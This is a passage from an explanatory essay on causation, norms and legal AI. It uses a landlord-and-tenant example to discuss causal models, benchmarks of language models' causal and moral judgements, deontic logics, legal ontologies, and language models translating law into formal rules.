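Let D be 1 if the cold drives the tenant out, which requires T to be below 12 and the tenant to still live there (L = 0). Let E be 1 if the flat is empty within 30 days, which happens if L = 1 or D = 1. In fact L = 1, D = 0 and E = 1. If we change L to 0 and let everything else respond, D becomes 1 and E stays 1. But if we change L to 0 and hold D at its actual value of 0, E becomes 0. Changing the locks was therefore a cause. Cutting the heating was not, because with L = 1 the flat is empty whatever the temperature.

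This definition doesn't refer to norms, but it often yields several causes where people name one. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *MoCa* of a merry-go-round horse that can carry only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks. The horse would have held if either child had stayed off, so both are causes under the definition. People tend to say yes when asked whether Billy caused the horse to break, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people select the event that violated a norm as the cause.

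People need not be making a mistake when norms affect their causal judgements. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests that speakers name the cause that would be most useful to a listener who wants to control the outcome. It also cites evidence that people choose the unusual event as the cause when two events were both needed, but the usual one when either would have been enough. Alternatively, people may hear "Did Billy cause it?" as "Is Billy to blame?", in which case norms affect how they interpret the question, not what they believe happened.

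### Causes in law

Courts usually start with the but-for test. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a doctor sent away a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The court found the doctor negligent but did not hold the hospital liable, because the man would probably have died even with treatment.

A but-for cause isn't always a legal cause, meaning one for which the law holds somebody responsible. Suppose the landlord locks the tenant out in January. If he sleeps on the doorstep and gets hypothermia, a court would probably hold the landlord responsible. If he goes to a hotel and the ceiling falls on him, it probably wouldn't, even though he would have been safe at home without the lockout. A structural causal model represents both injuries in the same way, as outcomes that depend on L. Courts distinguish them by asking, for example, whether a reasonable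 person would have foreseen that kind of harm.

Some American lawyers concluded that only the but-for test is about causes and that the rest is policy about who should pay. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued instead that courts largely apply distinctions that ordinary people also make. A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped cigarette, but we call the cigarette the cause because oxygen is normally there. In a factory process designed to exclude oxygen, an oxygen leak could be the cause. A later deliberate act can also displace an earlier cause. If a thief robs the tenant on the doorstep, we would normally say the thief caused the loss.

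Hart and Honoré make a good case that legal causation is more than policy, but their own criteria involve norms. If flowers die for lack of water, we say the cause was the gardener's failure to water them and not the neighbour's, because watering them was the gardener's job.

A rule against causing harm may need other norms to determine who caused it. Suppose a lease makes whoever causes a burst pipe pay for it. A pipe freezes and bursts because the landlord left the boiler broken and the tenant left a window open, and either fault alone would have been harmless. Predicting whether the pipe will freeze requires no norms, but to decide who caused the burst, we might look at who had a duty to maintain the boiler and who had a duty to close the window. This isn't circular, because those duties don't depend on who caused the burst, but we have to settle them before applying the lease's rule about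 who pays.

### Whether language models judge as people do

*MoCa* tested whether early language models make these judgements as people do. Nie and colleagues took 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers. For each story, 25 people answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a character caused the damage or whether an action was morally permissible. A story was labelled "yes" if more than 60% said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise.

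GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. But a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have agreed with people on 46.8% of the moral stories, because they were divided on 29 of the 62. On the unambiguous stories, GPT-4 did better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" story above a random "no" story, was 0.61 for the causal stories and 0.74 for the moral ones, where 0.5 is chance.

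The researchers also measured how much each feature of a story mattered, by subtracting the average rate of "yes" answers without the feature from the rate with it. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. Like people, GPT-4 tended to treat events that broke a rule as causes more often than events that were merely unusual, while ChatGPT tended to do the opposite. People generally judge harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. However, each story combines several features, and 62 dilemmas are too few to separate their effects well.

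Zhang and colleagues tried to improve causal judgements by supplying the theory. The language model first lists the events in a story, then decides whether each was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, broke a norm or was intentional. A fixed procedure combines most of these labels into an answer. In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine, which is her job. Kate, from another department, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks. According to the answer key, Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown, because it would not have broken if she had oiled it and she knowingly left it dry.

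With this method, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.8% on a set of 1,093 stories. This set favours the method, because 930 of the stories were GPT-4o's rewrites of others, and the researchers checked the stories' answers with the same fixed procedure that the method uses. The original collection is a better test because its answers came from experiments with people. GPT-4 improved from 62.5% to 74.6% on that collection's questions about causes, although the researchers probably had these stories in mind when they designed the procedure. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 57.1% on the larger set without the theory and 69.7% with it.

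The answer key takes norms into account, so these scores don't measure only how well a model understands machines. A model that correctly traced every effect but ignored whose job it was could still lose marks. Some researchers now explain the role of norms in the prompt. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) uses a prompt stating that an ordinary person usually does not call an explicitly permitted act "the cause", but does call a prohibited act "the cause".

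### Liability in Chinese courts

Judges have to combine causal and normative judgements when they decide who is liable for an injury. *LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 1,000 Chinese court judgments about torts, which are civil wrongs such as carelessly injuring someone. In one case, a man was hurt while loading trees onto the defendant's tractor and claimed about 100,000 yuan. The model has to work out from the facts and claims who is liable, for what share, and how much they must pay.

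Liability depends on conduct, harm, causation and fault. These four elements structure the analysis, but the test doesn't score them separately. It gives each answer a single liability score that covers the liable parties, their shares, the remedies and the legal justification. Without help, the eight models scored between 13.2 and 26.4 out of 100. A prompt that took them through the legal steps raised every score, with DeepSeek-R1 highest at 41.7. By contrast, all the models identified the plaintiffs almost perfectly.

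A low liability score could mean that a model misjudged the cause, misjudged the fault, or got both right but disagreed with the court about whether the defendant should bear 30% or 50% of the loss. One could find out by varying a single element of a case. For example, two versions of a case like Barnett's could keep the doctor's negligence the same but make the arsenic poisoning treatable in only one. A model that held the hospital liable in both versions would be ignoring causation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

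### Moral permissibility in models from 2026

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five models judged it permissible to divert the trolley. One reason GPT-5.5 gave was that diverting it does not use the worker on the side track as a tool for saving the other five people, or at least does so less directly than in other versions of the problem. GPT-5.5 thus drew a distinction to which the models in *MoCa* seemed insensitive, but the trolley problem is so famous that it may have been repeating a textbook answer.

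The five models all agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21, which included footbridge variants. Madur describes agreement on those 21 as close to chance, but they were selected because the models disagreed. On average, 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models gave the same verdict on these scenarios. When five models disagree, they can only split 4 to 1, which leaves 6 agreeing pairs, or 3 to 2, which leaves 4. An average of 5.4 therefore means that only one model disagreed with the rest in about 15 of the 21 scenarios.

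Turning on reasoning changed only 1% to 9% of each model's verdicts, a much smaller effect than Andrieu and Sileo found for logic problems. Perhaps thinking longer helps less when there is no agreed answer. But the models were set to reason lightly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning averaged only 33 tokens (short pieces of text). Madur also had no human answers for comparison.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' decisions on dilemmas with the human vote and found that they matched between 62% and 88% of the time. It also presented each dilemma with and without a description of the consequences. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the same decision both times in 84% to 88% of cases. They may still have considered the consequences, which they could often have predicted from the dilemma itself.

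Irrelevant features can also change a model's judgement. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding emotional associations reversed up to 20% of models' judgements about whether a claim was reasonable, and that smaller models were affected more. People's judgements showed no such systematic shift.

Researchers need to change one feature at a time to find out which features a model responds to. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made eight versions of each dilemma by independently varying whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it requires personal force, and whether the person deciding benefits. This separates features that the stories in *MoCa* often combined.

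The dilemmas also varied in how many people an action would save and sacrifice. When Llama 3.2 90B read them as text, its probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. When it saw the same dilemmas as pictures, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. The models had no trouble reading the text in the pictures, so Llama presumably had the numbers but didn't use them. A norm about outcomes would give little protection if an agent followed it in text but not in pictures.

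### Logics that build norms on causal rules

Some logicians connect norms and causes more closely than standard deontic logic does. For Hans Kelsen, a legal norm links unwanted behaviour to a sanction in much the same way as a natural law links a cause to its effect. Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor (2023), in *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective*, turn this into a logic whose rules lead from states of affairs to an authority's disapproval or approval. For the flat, they might look like this:

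- locks changed and tenant has no key ⇒ tenant excluded
- tenant excluded ⇒ disapproval 1
- tenant excluded and access not restored ⇒ disapproval 2
- notice given and rent raised ⇒ approval 1

Something is obligatory if its absence triggers a disapproval. Each breach has its own disapproval, so the logic can represent duties that arise when another duty is breached. For example, a landlord who locks a tenant out and then lets him back in incurs the disapproval for the lockout but avoids the one for failing to let him back in.

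Strong permission works similarly, but covers only the weakest condition that triggers an approval. Without this restriction, the landlord would have permission to give notice, raise the rent and change the locks, because doing all three would also trigger approval 1.

The logic also distinguishes kinds of conflict. A park's ban on dogs conflicts with a dog-sitter's obligations only once the sitter has promised to bring a dog there. If one rule permits what another forbids, a person can avoid a breach by not using the permission. Ciabattoni and colleagues identify such conflicts but leave resolving them to future work, whereas defeasible deontic logic resolves them using a ranking of rules.

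These rules resemble causal laws only in form. A lockout triggers disapproval because an authority has decided that it should, and no experiment on locks could reveal this. Disapproval means a commitment to punish, not a forecast of punishment. Predicting how cold the flat will get requires a separate causal model.

Other logics start from such a model. Niû Têng-úi (梁廷瑋), in *Deontic Logic Turning to Reasons*, treats a reason for an action as a causal path from the action to an outcome, together with someone's attitude to that outcome. "Cutting the heating will empty the flat" supports no conclusion about what anyone ought to do until we add whether somebody wants the flat empty. This helps with one oddity of standard deontic logic, where it is obligatory that the heating is either on or off. No action affects whether that is true, so on this account there is no reason for it and no duty.

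The same causal path can give opposite reasons depending on whose attitude counts, since the landlord wants the flat empty and the tenant doesn't. Niû deliberately leaves open what makes an outcome desirable. For legal permissibility, the law would have to determine this, and we would have to work it out from the rules.

*A logic for instrumental obligation* (Yan and He, 2025) adds a ranking of outcomes to a structural causal model. "In order to achieve X, you ought to do Y" is true if X is not yet the case, the intervention Y brings X about, and no other intervention that brings X about has a better result. In the paper's example, exercise and pills would both make John lose weight, but the pills have side effects. Avoiding side effects ranks highest, so to lose weight he ought to exercise.

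The advantage is that each claim about what someone ought to do can be checked against equations. But the definition requires only that no alternative be better, so it awkwardly makes two equally good methods both obligatory. If the ranking depends only on whether the flat becomes empty lawfully, the landlord ought to go to court and also ought to give notice of a rent rise, although either would be enough.

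The ranking of outcomes also comes from outside the causal model. If outcomes are ranked only by how small V is, then the landlord ought to change the locks to empty the flat. This "ought" relates means to ends, as in Yan and He's example of a fugitive who ought to mingle with the crowd to evade arrest. To get the legal answer, we would have to add the variable U for unlawful exclusion, which comes from the rules, and rank outcomes with U = 0 above the others.

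People often don't know what their actions will cause. In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) therefore treats an action as obligatory if it has the highest expected value, based on how desirable and how likely its outcomes are. One application is a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts as floodwater rises. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine. We ought to block neither, even though we know that blocking one of the shafts would save everybody.

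This treatment of the miners is convincing, but a prohibition is harder to express as a value. If whoever sets the values puts a high enough value on an empty flat, the lockout may have the highest expected value and would then be obligatory. To prevent this, they would have to give every breach a value so low that no gain could make up for it, and then even a tiny risk of a breach could outweigh everything else.

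## What a legal ontology contains and how law is translated into one

The flat's equations are about locks, degrees and days, while its rules are about tenants, court orders and exclusion. Before a program can check a predicted lock change against a rule on exclusion, somebody has to specify how the two vocabularies relate. A legal ontology does this systematically.

The word comes from philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists. In computing, an ontology describes the kinds of thing in some domain in a form that a program can process. It consists of classes (the kinds), relations that can hold between their members, and axioms, which are statements that always hold. Here is a small one for the flat:

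- Classes: person, flat, tenancy, court, letting agent, document, lock change and exclusion. Lease, notice and court order are subclasses of document.
- Relations: a tenancy has a landlord, has a tenant and covers a flat. A lease creates a tenancy. A landlord gives a notice, and a court issues a court order.
- Axioms: every tenancy has at least one landlord and one tenant, and covers exactly one flat. Nobody is both landlord and tenant in the same tenancy. Only courts issue court orders. No letting agent is a court.

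"Landlord" and "tenant" are relations here because they are roles, and the same person may let out one flat and rent another. We can still define a class of tenants as everyone who is the tenant in some tenancy.

A program called a reasoner draws conclusions from the axioms and the facts of a case. Suppose an assistant classifies a letter from a letting agent as a court order. Only courts issue court orders and no letting agent is a court, so the reasoner reports an inconsistency. When "court order" was just a label in defeasible deontic logic, the same mistake led to the false conclusion that the landlord had a permission. The reasoner would miss the mistake if the assistant did not record who sent the letter.

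A rule base, such as r1 to r6, states what is obligatory or permitted and when. The ontology defines what the words in those rules refer to. It can assign "excluded" and "locked out" to one class, so that rules using different phrases still conflict when they should. Rule bases and ontologies overlap, because an ontology's axioms also support inferences and some designers write norms as classes.

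An ontology differs more clearly from a causal model, because it has no equation for how cold the flat will get and cannot represent an intervention. "Every tenancy covers a flat" is part of what we mean by a tenancy, so it holds whatever the landlord does, whereas "The flat is at 19 degrees when the heating is on" stops being true if she takes out the windows.

### Counts-as rules

Searle held that institutional facts depend on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, raising a hand counts as making a bid at an auction. The example of the flat needs a similar rule, under which changing the lock counts as excluding the tenant if he lives there and has no key to the new lock. The conditions matter because a landlord who replaces a broken lock and gives the tenant the new key has not excluded him.

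When the rule's conditions hold, changing the locks is itself excluding the tenant, not a cause of a later exclusion. The rule is easy to mistake for a causal law because both have an if-then form, but they differ under intervention. Cutting the heating makes the flat cold, but someone could still keep it at 19 degrees with electric heaters, so H = 0 with do(T = 19) describes a possible situation. Nobody can leave the tenant living there without a key and also prevent him from being excluded in the sense of the rule. They would have to change one of those facts, for instance by giving him a key, or change the rule.

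The same is true of the variable U, for unlawful exclusion. No one could set U to 0 while leaving the locks, the law, the court's decision and the tenant's presence unchanged, even though its equation looked like the others. Definitions like this fit better in an ontology than among the causal equations.

Counts-as rules can also extend an existing norm to new acts. Rule 4 did not cover removing the windows, because the heating stayed on. If a court held that removing them counts as failing to heat the flat, rule 4 would cover it without any change to the rule or the equation for T. But as Bakshi argued, acts of eviction share no physical feature, so a list of acts that count as exclusion will probably never be complete.

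### Duties, liberties and powers

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations. He sorted these relations into pairs in which one person's position always comes with a matching position for someone else.

| One party has | The other has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | The tenant has a claim that the landlord keep the heating on, and she has a duty to him to do so. |
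| A liberty | No claim | The tenant is free to have friends to dinner, and the landlord has no claim that he refrain. |
| A power | A liability | A court can order the tenant out, so he is liable to lose his claim to stay. |
| An immunity | No power | The neighbour cannot end the tenancy, so the tenant is immune from losing it that way. |

The operators O, P and F cover duties and liberties but leave out the person to whom a duty is owed. None of them represents a power, which is an ability to change legal relations. Having a power is different from having permission to use it. Suppose the landlord tells her letting agent not to let to students, and he signs a lease with one anyway. If the student had no reason to suspect the restriction, the lease will usually bind the landlord, because the agent had the power to create the tenancy even though he lacked her permission.

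A court exercises a power when it issues an order allowing a landlord to exclude a tenant. Before the order, the tenant has a claim not to be excluded and the landlord has a matching duty. After it, she has a liberty to exclude him and he has no claim that she refrain. The order changes what is permissible without physically changing the flat. If the landlord changes the locks without an order, she still has her duty not to exclude him, and she acquires another duty to let him back in.

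An ontology can therefore describe an act by its legal effects, much as Fikes and Nilsson's planning program described one by its physical effects. The precondition for granting a court order would be that the landlord has filed suit and proved her case, and the effect would be that the tenant's claim ends and the landlord's liberty begins.

Hohfeld's scheme also reveals an ambiguity in rule 5, which lets the landlord raise the rent after 60 days' notice, "and not sooner". So far we have treated an early increase as forbidden, but the rule could instead mean that she has no power to raise the rent early. A demand for 1,500 tomorrow would then have no legal effect. The tenant would still owe 1,000, and the landlord would break no duty by asking for more. The equations are the same under both readings, because R is the rent the tenant believes he has to pay, and he may leave over a demand that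 is legally void.

### What existing designs represent

Legal ontologies differ in which of these things they include. Researchers in Amsterdam developed two early ones, FOLaw and LRI-Core. Sartor, Francesconi and Wyner, in *Using LLMs to Develop Legal Rule Ontologies for Compliance Checking*, describe them as modelling dependencies in legal reasoning and the common-sense concepts underlying it. FOLaw sorts legal knowledge by its function in an argument. It separates norms from knowledge of the world, which includes the causal knowledge needed to decide who is responsible for something. LRI-Core starts with ordinary categories such as physical objects, mental states, processes and roles. This is a sensible base because statutes mostly regulate everyday life, and words such as "door", "promise" and "leave" mean much the same in a lease as anywhere else. But someone still has to add norms to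 these categories to determine whether, for example, a lockout is permissible.

Other designers start with a very general ontology, meant for every subject from biology to warfare, and place law within it. Mandrick and Hobai do this in *Units of Analysis for the Legal Domain* with a Legal Document Ontology. They separate a law's content from the documents that carry it, so a section that appears in both a textbook and a database counts as one law. The ontology's relations include permitting, prohibiting and requiring an activity, which a program could use to find every law that prohibits a given act. Mandrick and Hobai also separate definitions, which describe, from prescriptions, and cite Hume's complaint about "is" and "ought" as a reason.

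Mandrick and Hobai hold that a legal prescription is always about an action, so they treat a gun law as prohibiting acts of obtaining guns, not guns. This view fits a rule such as "do not change the locks". It fits less well with a norm on outcomes, such as "the flat must not fall below 18 degrees", which a modeller would have to restate as a requirement on what the landlord does.

LegalRuleML is a file format for rules. A file can store each rule with the passage it comes from, the dates when it was in force and competing interpretations of it, which helps people check a translation or update it after the law changes. But the format does not determine what follows from the rules. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) points out that somebody must translate the rules into another language before a program can apply them.

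FLINT, a formal language from the Netherlands, comes closest to Hohfeld. It describes an act by listing who can perform it, towards whom and under what conditions, and which facts and duties it creates or ends. The court order above would fit this form almost unchanged. A related language, eFLINT, can run these descriptions to work out the legal situation after a series of acts. FLINT is therefore better suited than the other designs to questions like "What may the landlord do once the court has ruled?", but it doesn't predict whether the tenant will leave.

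In OWL, the Web Ontology Language, checking compliance is a classification task. For rule 4, a designer would define a class of landlords who have a tenant in winter, and within it a class of compliant landlords, whose heating is on, and a class of violating landlords, whose heating is off. The reasoner then determines which class the actual landlord belongs to.

Exceptions are awkward in OWL because new facts can never remove an earlier conclusion. If the axioms place everyone who excludes a tenant in the violating class, adding a court order won't take the landlord out of it. According to Robaldo and Pozzato's review of such systems, one solution is to put exceptional cases in their own subclasses, separate from the ordinary compliant cases. The designer then has to anticipate each exception. OWL also does not treat missing information as false, so if the definition of a violation includes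 "no court order", the file must explicitly state that there is none. Robaldo and Pozzato add that OWL lacks the tools for totals and for reasoning about time, which some norms require, such as Rule 5 with its 60 days' notice.

### Storing two duties that conflict

In the case of the leaking boiler, a safety rule required the heating to be off, rule 4 required it to be on, and neither outranked the other. This is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. For example, "the heating is permitted" implies "the heating is permitted or the tenant owes a million pounds". Combined with "the heating is not permitted", this implies that the tenant owes a million pounds.

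Robaldo and Pozzato built an ontology that avoids this. It uses RDF, a standard data format that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and a version of the format that also allows statements about other statements. In the landlord's case it would proceed as follows:

1. Rule 4 makes having the heating on obligatory, so having it on is permitted.
2. The safety rule makes having it off obligatory, so having it on is not permitted.
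3. The ontology links these two conclusions with the relation "is in conflict with" and stores the link as a further fact.

The million pounds does not follow, because Robaldo and Pozzato left out the rule that lets someone join any claim to a true statement with "or". They reserve a separate relation, "is in contradiction with", for claims that cannot both be true, such as the claims that an animal is a dog and that it is a cat. It is unfortunate but possible for someone to have two duties that cannot both be fulfilled, so this relation does not apply to them.

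Whatever the landlord does about the boiler, the ontology records that she has complied with one duty and violated the other. This seems safer than the result in defeasible deontic logic, where she was free to keep the boiler running. A program that finds a recorded conflict can at least alert somebody. Robaldo and Pozzato want to help legislators find and remove such conflicts.

They define a conflict in terms of violation, following Kelsen, which lets them include cases that many logics ignore. If one clause of a lease requires rent in cash and another requires it by card, the conflict concerns only how the tenant pays. If someone must pay £3 and must not use cash, there is no conflict as long as they can pay by card. But in one of their examples, the only parking meter in the area takes only cash, so the driver cannot follow both norms. This conflict depends on a fact about the meter,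 which is the kind of fact a world model would hold.

The ontology does not currently rank rules, so it would report a conflict between rule 1 and a court order, although the order is an exception to the rule. Robaldo and Pozzato suggest adding priorities with another web language. A usable system would need both priorities and conflict detection, so that it applied exceptions and reported only the remaining conflicts.

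### Translation into defeasible deontic logic

Translating law by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Horner and colleagues gave models 22 short passages from an Australian code on how phone companies must handle complaints. The models translated the passages into defeasible deontic logic, and the researchers compared the results with 52 rules that experts had written for the same passages. In the table, a rule counts as a match only if its conditions and conclusion both had the same meaning as those of an expert's rule.

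| Set-up | Model | Rules written | Matches | Share of its rules that matched | Share of the 52 expert rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| One passage at a time | o3 | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| All passages at once | GPT-4o | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| All passages at once | o4-mini | 47 | 36 | 77% | 69% |
| Extra training on 44 other passages | GPT-4o | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
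| Terms first, then rules | DeepSeek-R1, then GPT-4o | 44 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

Extra training gave the best balance, but its row shows the best of three training configurations, and another found only 24 of the expert rules. Splitting the work into two stages did not help, and Horner and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the first stage, in which a model chose the terms.

The models never confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition. This is encouraging after GPT-4o's trouble with obligations that contained no word like "must", though a code of conduct probably states its duties more explicitly than everyday sentences do. But one model wrote "resolve in 15 days" in one rule and "resolved by 15 days" in another, and the logic treats these as unrelated. Another passage allows a company to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models invented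 a label for "complied with clause (c)" that no other rule could establish, so that part of the rule could never apply.

An agreed vocabulary should prevent such errors. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning, but after they agreed on a common set of terms, 26% to 53% did. This is a good argument for building the ontology first. It also makes the models' 69% seem respectable, since a second team of experts might not have matched the first much better. However, the two studies used different laws and comparisons.

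When Horner and colleagues gave the models the terms from earlier passages, however, the models reused them more often but in the wrong places. A list of terms does not explain what each one means. Adding definitions, classes and relations might help, but this experiment did not test that.

The match rates also don't cover how rules are ranked, because the passages contained few cases where one rule overrides another and the researchers did not ask for the ranking. Without the ranking r2 > r1, the logic cannot derive the landlord's express permission to exclude a tenant after a court order. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

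### From the Highway Code to classes

Sartor and colleagues used language models to translate the Highway Code's rules about road junctions in Britain into OWL, for use in driverless cars. A model receives one solved example, splits the rule into its subject, conditions and conclusion, and writes the classes. Software then checks the syntax and runs queries about the structure, such as whether the compliant and violating classes exclude each other, and returns any errors to the model for correction. In one run, the model left out the statement that these two classes exclude each other and added it after the query failed.

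They compared models from five families but give no accuracy figures. Their published examples pass the structural checks but contain mistakes. At a junction with a "Stop" sign and a solid white line, Rule 171 of the Code requires drivers to stop before crossing the line, and then advises them to wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The Code marks legal requirements with the capitalised word "MUST", which here applies only to stopping. The translation puts a car in the violating class if it fails to stop or fails to wait, so it treats the advice as a legal requirement.

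The definition of that class has a more serious fault. It covers every vehicle that does not stop behind a line or does not wait for a gap, and under another axiom every such vehicle is at a junction with a "Stop" sign. Given a car recorded as not stopping behind a line on an open motorway, a reasoner would infer that there is a "Stop" sign. The same mistake with rule 4 would be to define a violating landlord as anyone whose heating is off, which would lead a reasoner to infer in July that it was winter. The definition should have included the junction as a condition.

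Two models also produced different versions of the next rule, which requires drivers to give way when they leave a junction with broken white lines across the road. The approach to the junction *may* also have a "Give Way" sign. Gemini 2.5's version correctly included only the lines as a condition, while Mistral Small 3.1's required both the lines and the sign. Sartor and colleagues praise Mistral's output for following the required structure, which it did, but it narrowed the rule by making the optional sign a condition.

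Test cases with known answers, such as a car on a motorway or a junction without a sign, could detect errors like these, which queries about structure cannot. Sartor and colleagues include such tests in their design, and describe their evaluation so far as preliminary and mostly structural.

### Which notation suits a language model

Results may also depend on the target language. In *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, Sileno and Marino compared ODRL, a web standard for stating how people may use digital content, with DPCL, a newer language for duties and powers that Sileno helped to design. No program was available to reason with either language, so they tested round trips, in which a model translated a short scenario into the notation, translated the result back into English, and then translated that English into the notation again.

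The table shows how similar the two English texts were and how closely the two formal versions matched, averaged over 48 scenarios. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | English, DPCL | English, ODRL | Formal, DPCL | Formal, ODRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

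With all four models, translations into DPCL preserved the English better than translations into ODRL. Sileno and Marino had expected models to do better with notations that are common in their training text, and ODRL is presumably the more common of the two. The prompts described each notation and gave examples, which may have made familiarity less important. The formal scores varied too much between scenarios to show clearly which notation was better.

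The contents of the prompt also affected the results. With GPT-5 mini and DPCL, adding only the formal description of the notation raised the similarity score for the two formal versions by 0.30 and lowered the score for the English by 0.04. Adding only examples lowered the formal score by 0.30 and raised the English score by 0.05.

A round trip is a weak test of translation, though. A model that pasted the whole English sentence into a text field would get a perfect score without formalising anything. A model that consistently encoded "may" as a duty and decoded that duty as "may" would also pass. Finding such errors requires asking questions about the encoded rules and checking the answers.

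### Vague terms

Even a perfect translator would have to deal with words whose meaning is unsettled. H. L. A. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that general terms have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, where a judge must make a choice that the rule doesn't determine.

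The main objection to legal ontologies is that every class needs a definition, and whoever writes it makes the judge's choice in advance, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a programmer defines "abandoned" in rule 3 as "absent for 30 days with the rent unpaid". A tenant then spends six weeks in hospital, and his rent payment fails. The software classifies the flat as abandoned, and the landlord changes the locks before any court has considered whether the tenant abandoned it. The same definition may be in use in a thousand other buildings.

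Translation can also make a rule look more precise than it is. In the Highway Code example, "wait for a safe gap" became a property with the value true or false, but whatever sets that value still has to settle the hard question of whether a gap is safe.

One reply is that a definition need not cover every case. An ontology can state that all cars are vehicles and that no pram is a vehicle, and leave roller skates out. An OWL reasoner then concludes neither that they are vehicles nor that they are not. The programmer who defined "abandoned" did not have to give a complete definition either.

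Defeasible rules allow a definition to change as courts decide cases. A tenant's absence for 30 days with the rent unpaid could create a presumption of abandonment, and a stronger rule could defeat it when the tenant is in hospital. If a court later recognises another excuse, somebody can add a rule without changing the old ones. Even Hart's clear cases may need defeasible rules. In 1958 the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked whether the ban on vehicles would apply to a working army truck that veterans wanted to put on a pedestal as a memorial.

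Another approach stores past cases instead of a definition. Imagine that courts have decided two cases about abandonment:

- A tenant was away for eight weeks and owed rent but had left his furniture. The court held that he had *not* abandoned the flat.
- A tenant was away for twelve weeks, owed rent and had taken his furniture. The court held that he had.

A new tenant has been away for six weeks, owes rent and has left his furniture. His case against abandonment is at least as strong as the first tenant's, so a program that follows precedent should reach the same result. Another tenant has been away for ten weeks, longer than the first tenant, and has taken his furniture, but unlike the second tenant he has paid his rent. Neither precedent settles his case, so the program can report that the question is open and list the points on each side.

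Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, describe a similar range in the history of the field. Research on expert systems aimed to encode a human interpretation precisely in a program that would apply it consistently. Work on argumentation represents the arguments for competing interpretations and how those arguments affect each other. Machine learning research has turned to generating interpretations automatically. The objection about advance decisions applies most directly to expert systems, but a language model asked whether a flat is "abandoned" also has to decide what counts as abandoned, and it may decide differently when someone rephrases the question.

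That comparison supports a more modest defence of formal definitions. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) accepts that formal rules do not capture all of the law, and argues that a trustworthy system should make interpretive choices explicit and open to audit instead of eliminating discretion. The tenant's lawyer can find the line that contains "30 days" and challenge it, whereas the corresponding assumption inside a language model would be much harder to find.

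These replies answer the objection when the decision can wait. A landlord's software can return "undecided" and leave the locks alone until a court rules. But a driverless car at a junction has to move or stay put within seconds. When "safe gap" is undecided, the car follows a default, and the engineer who chose that default, however good it is, has decided what the car may do in doubtful cases.

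### Theories of law in the design

Choosing among these methods also means taking a position on what law is. Grant Shanklin and three colleagues examined four families of legal AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Shanklin, Novelli, Sartor & Floridi on Legal AI Architectures* (2026). They argue that choices about how to represent legal knowledge and organise inference correspond, more or less closely, to positions in disputes among legal philosophers.

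Mandrick and Hobai define a law as, among other things, the output of a legislature. On that definition, the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong, which decided *Riggs v. Palmer*, is not a law unless a legislature has enacted it. Dworkin would have rejected the definition, and a lawyer in a system based largely on judges' decisions might too. Of the other designs above, a program that weighs competing arguments can more easily accommodate Dworkin's principles, and one trained to predict judgments fits Holmes's view of law as prophecies of what courts will do.

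Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that one cannot fully infer a system's assumptions from its behavior. Two programs might both forbid every ordinary lockout, one because a rule prohibits it and the other because courts usually rule against the landlord. If the courts stopped enforcing the rule, the first program would still class a lockout as forbidden, but the second would come to treat it as allowed.

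They therefore want designers to match a system's assumptions to its legal setting, and warn that a single design may not suit the variety of legal practice. For the flat, a system could use fixed rules to count the 60 days of notice and stored cases to decide whether a tenant has abandoned his home.

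## Joining a learned world model to legal rules in a robot planner

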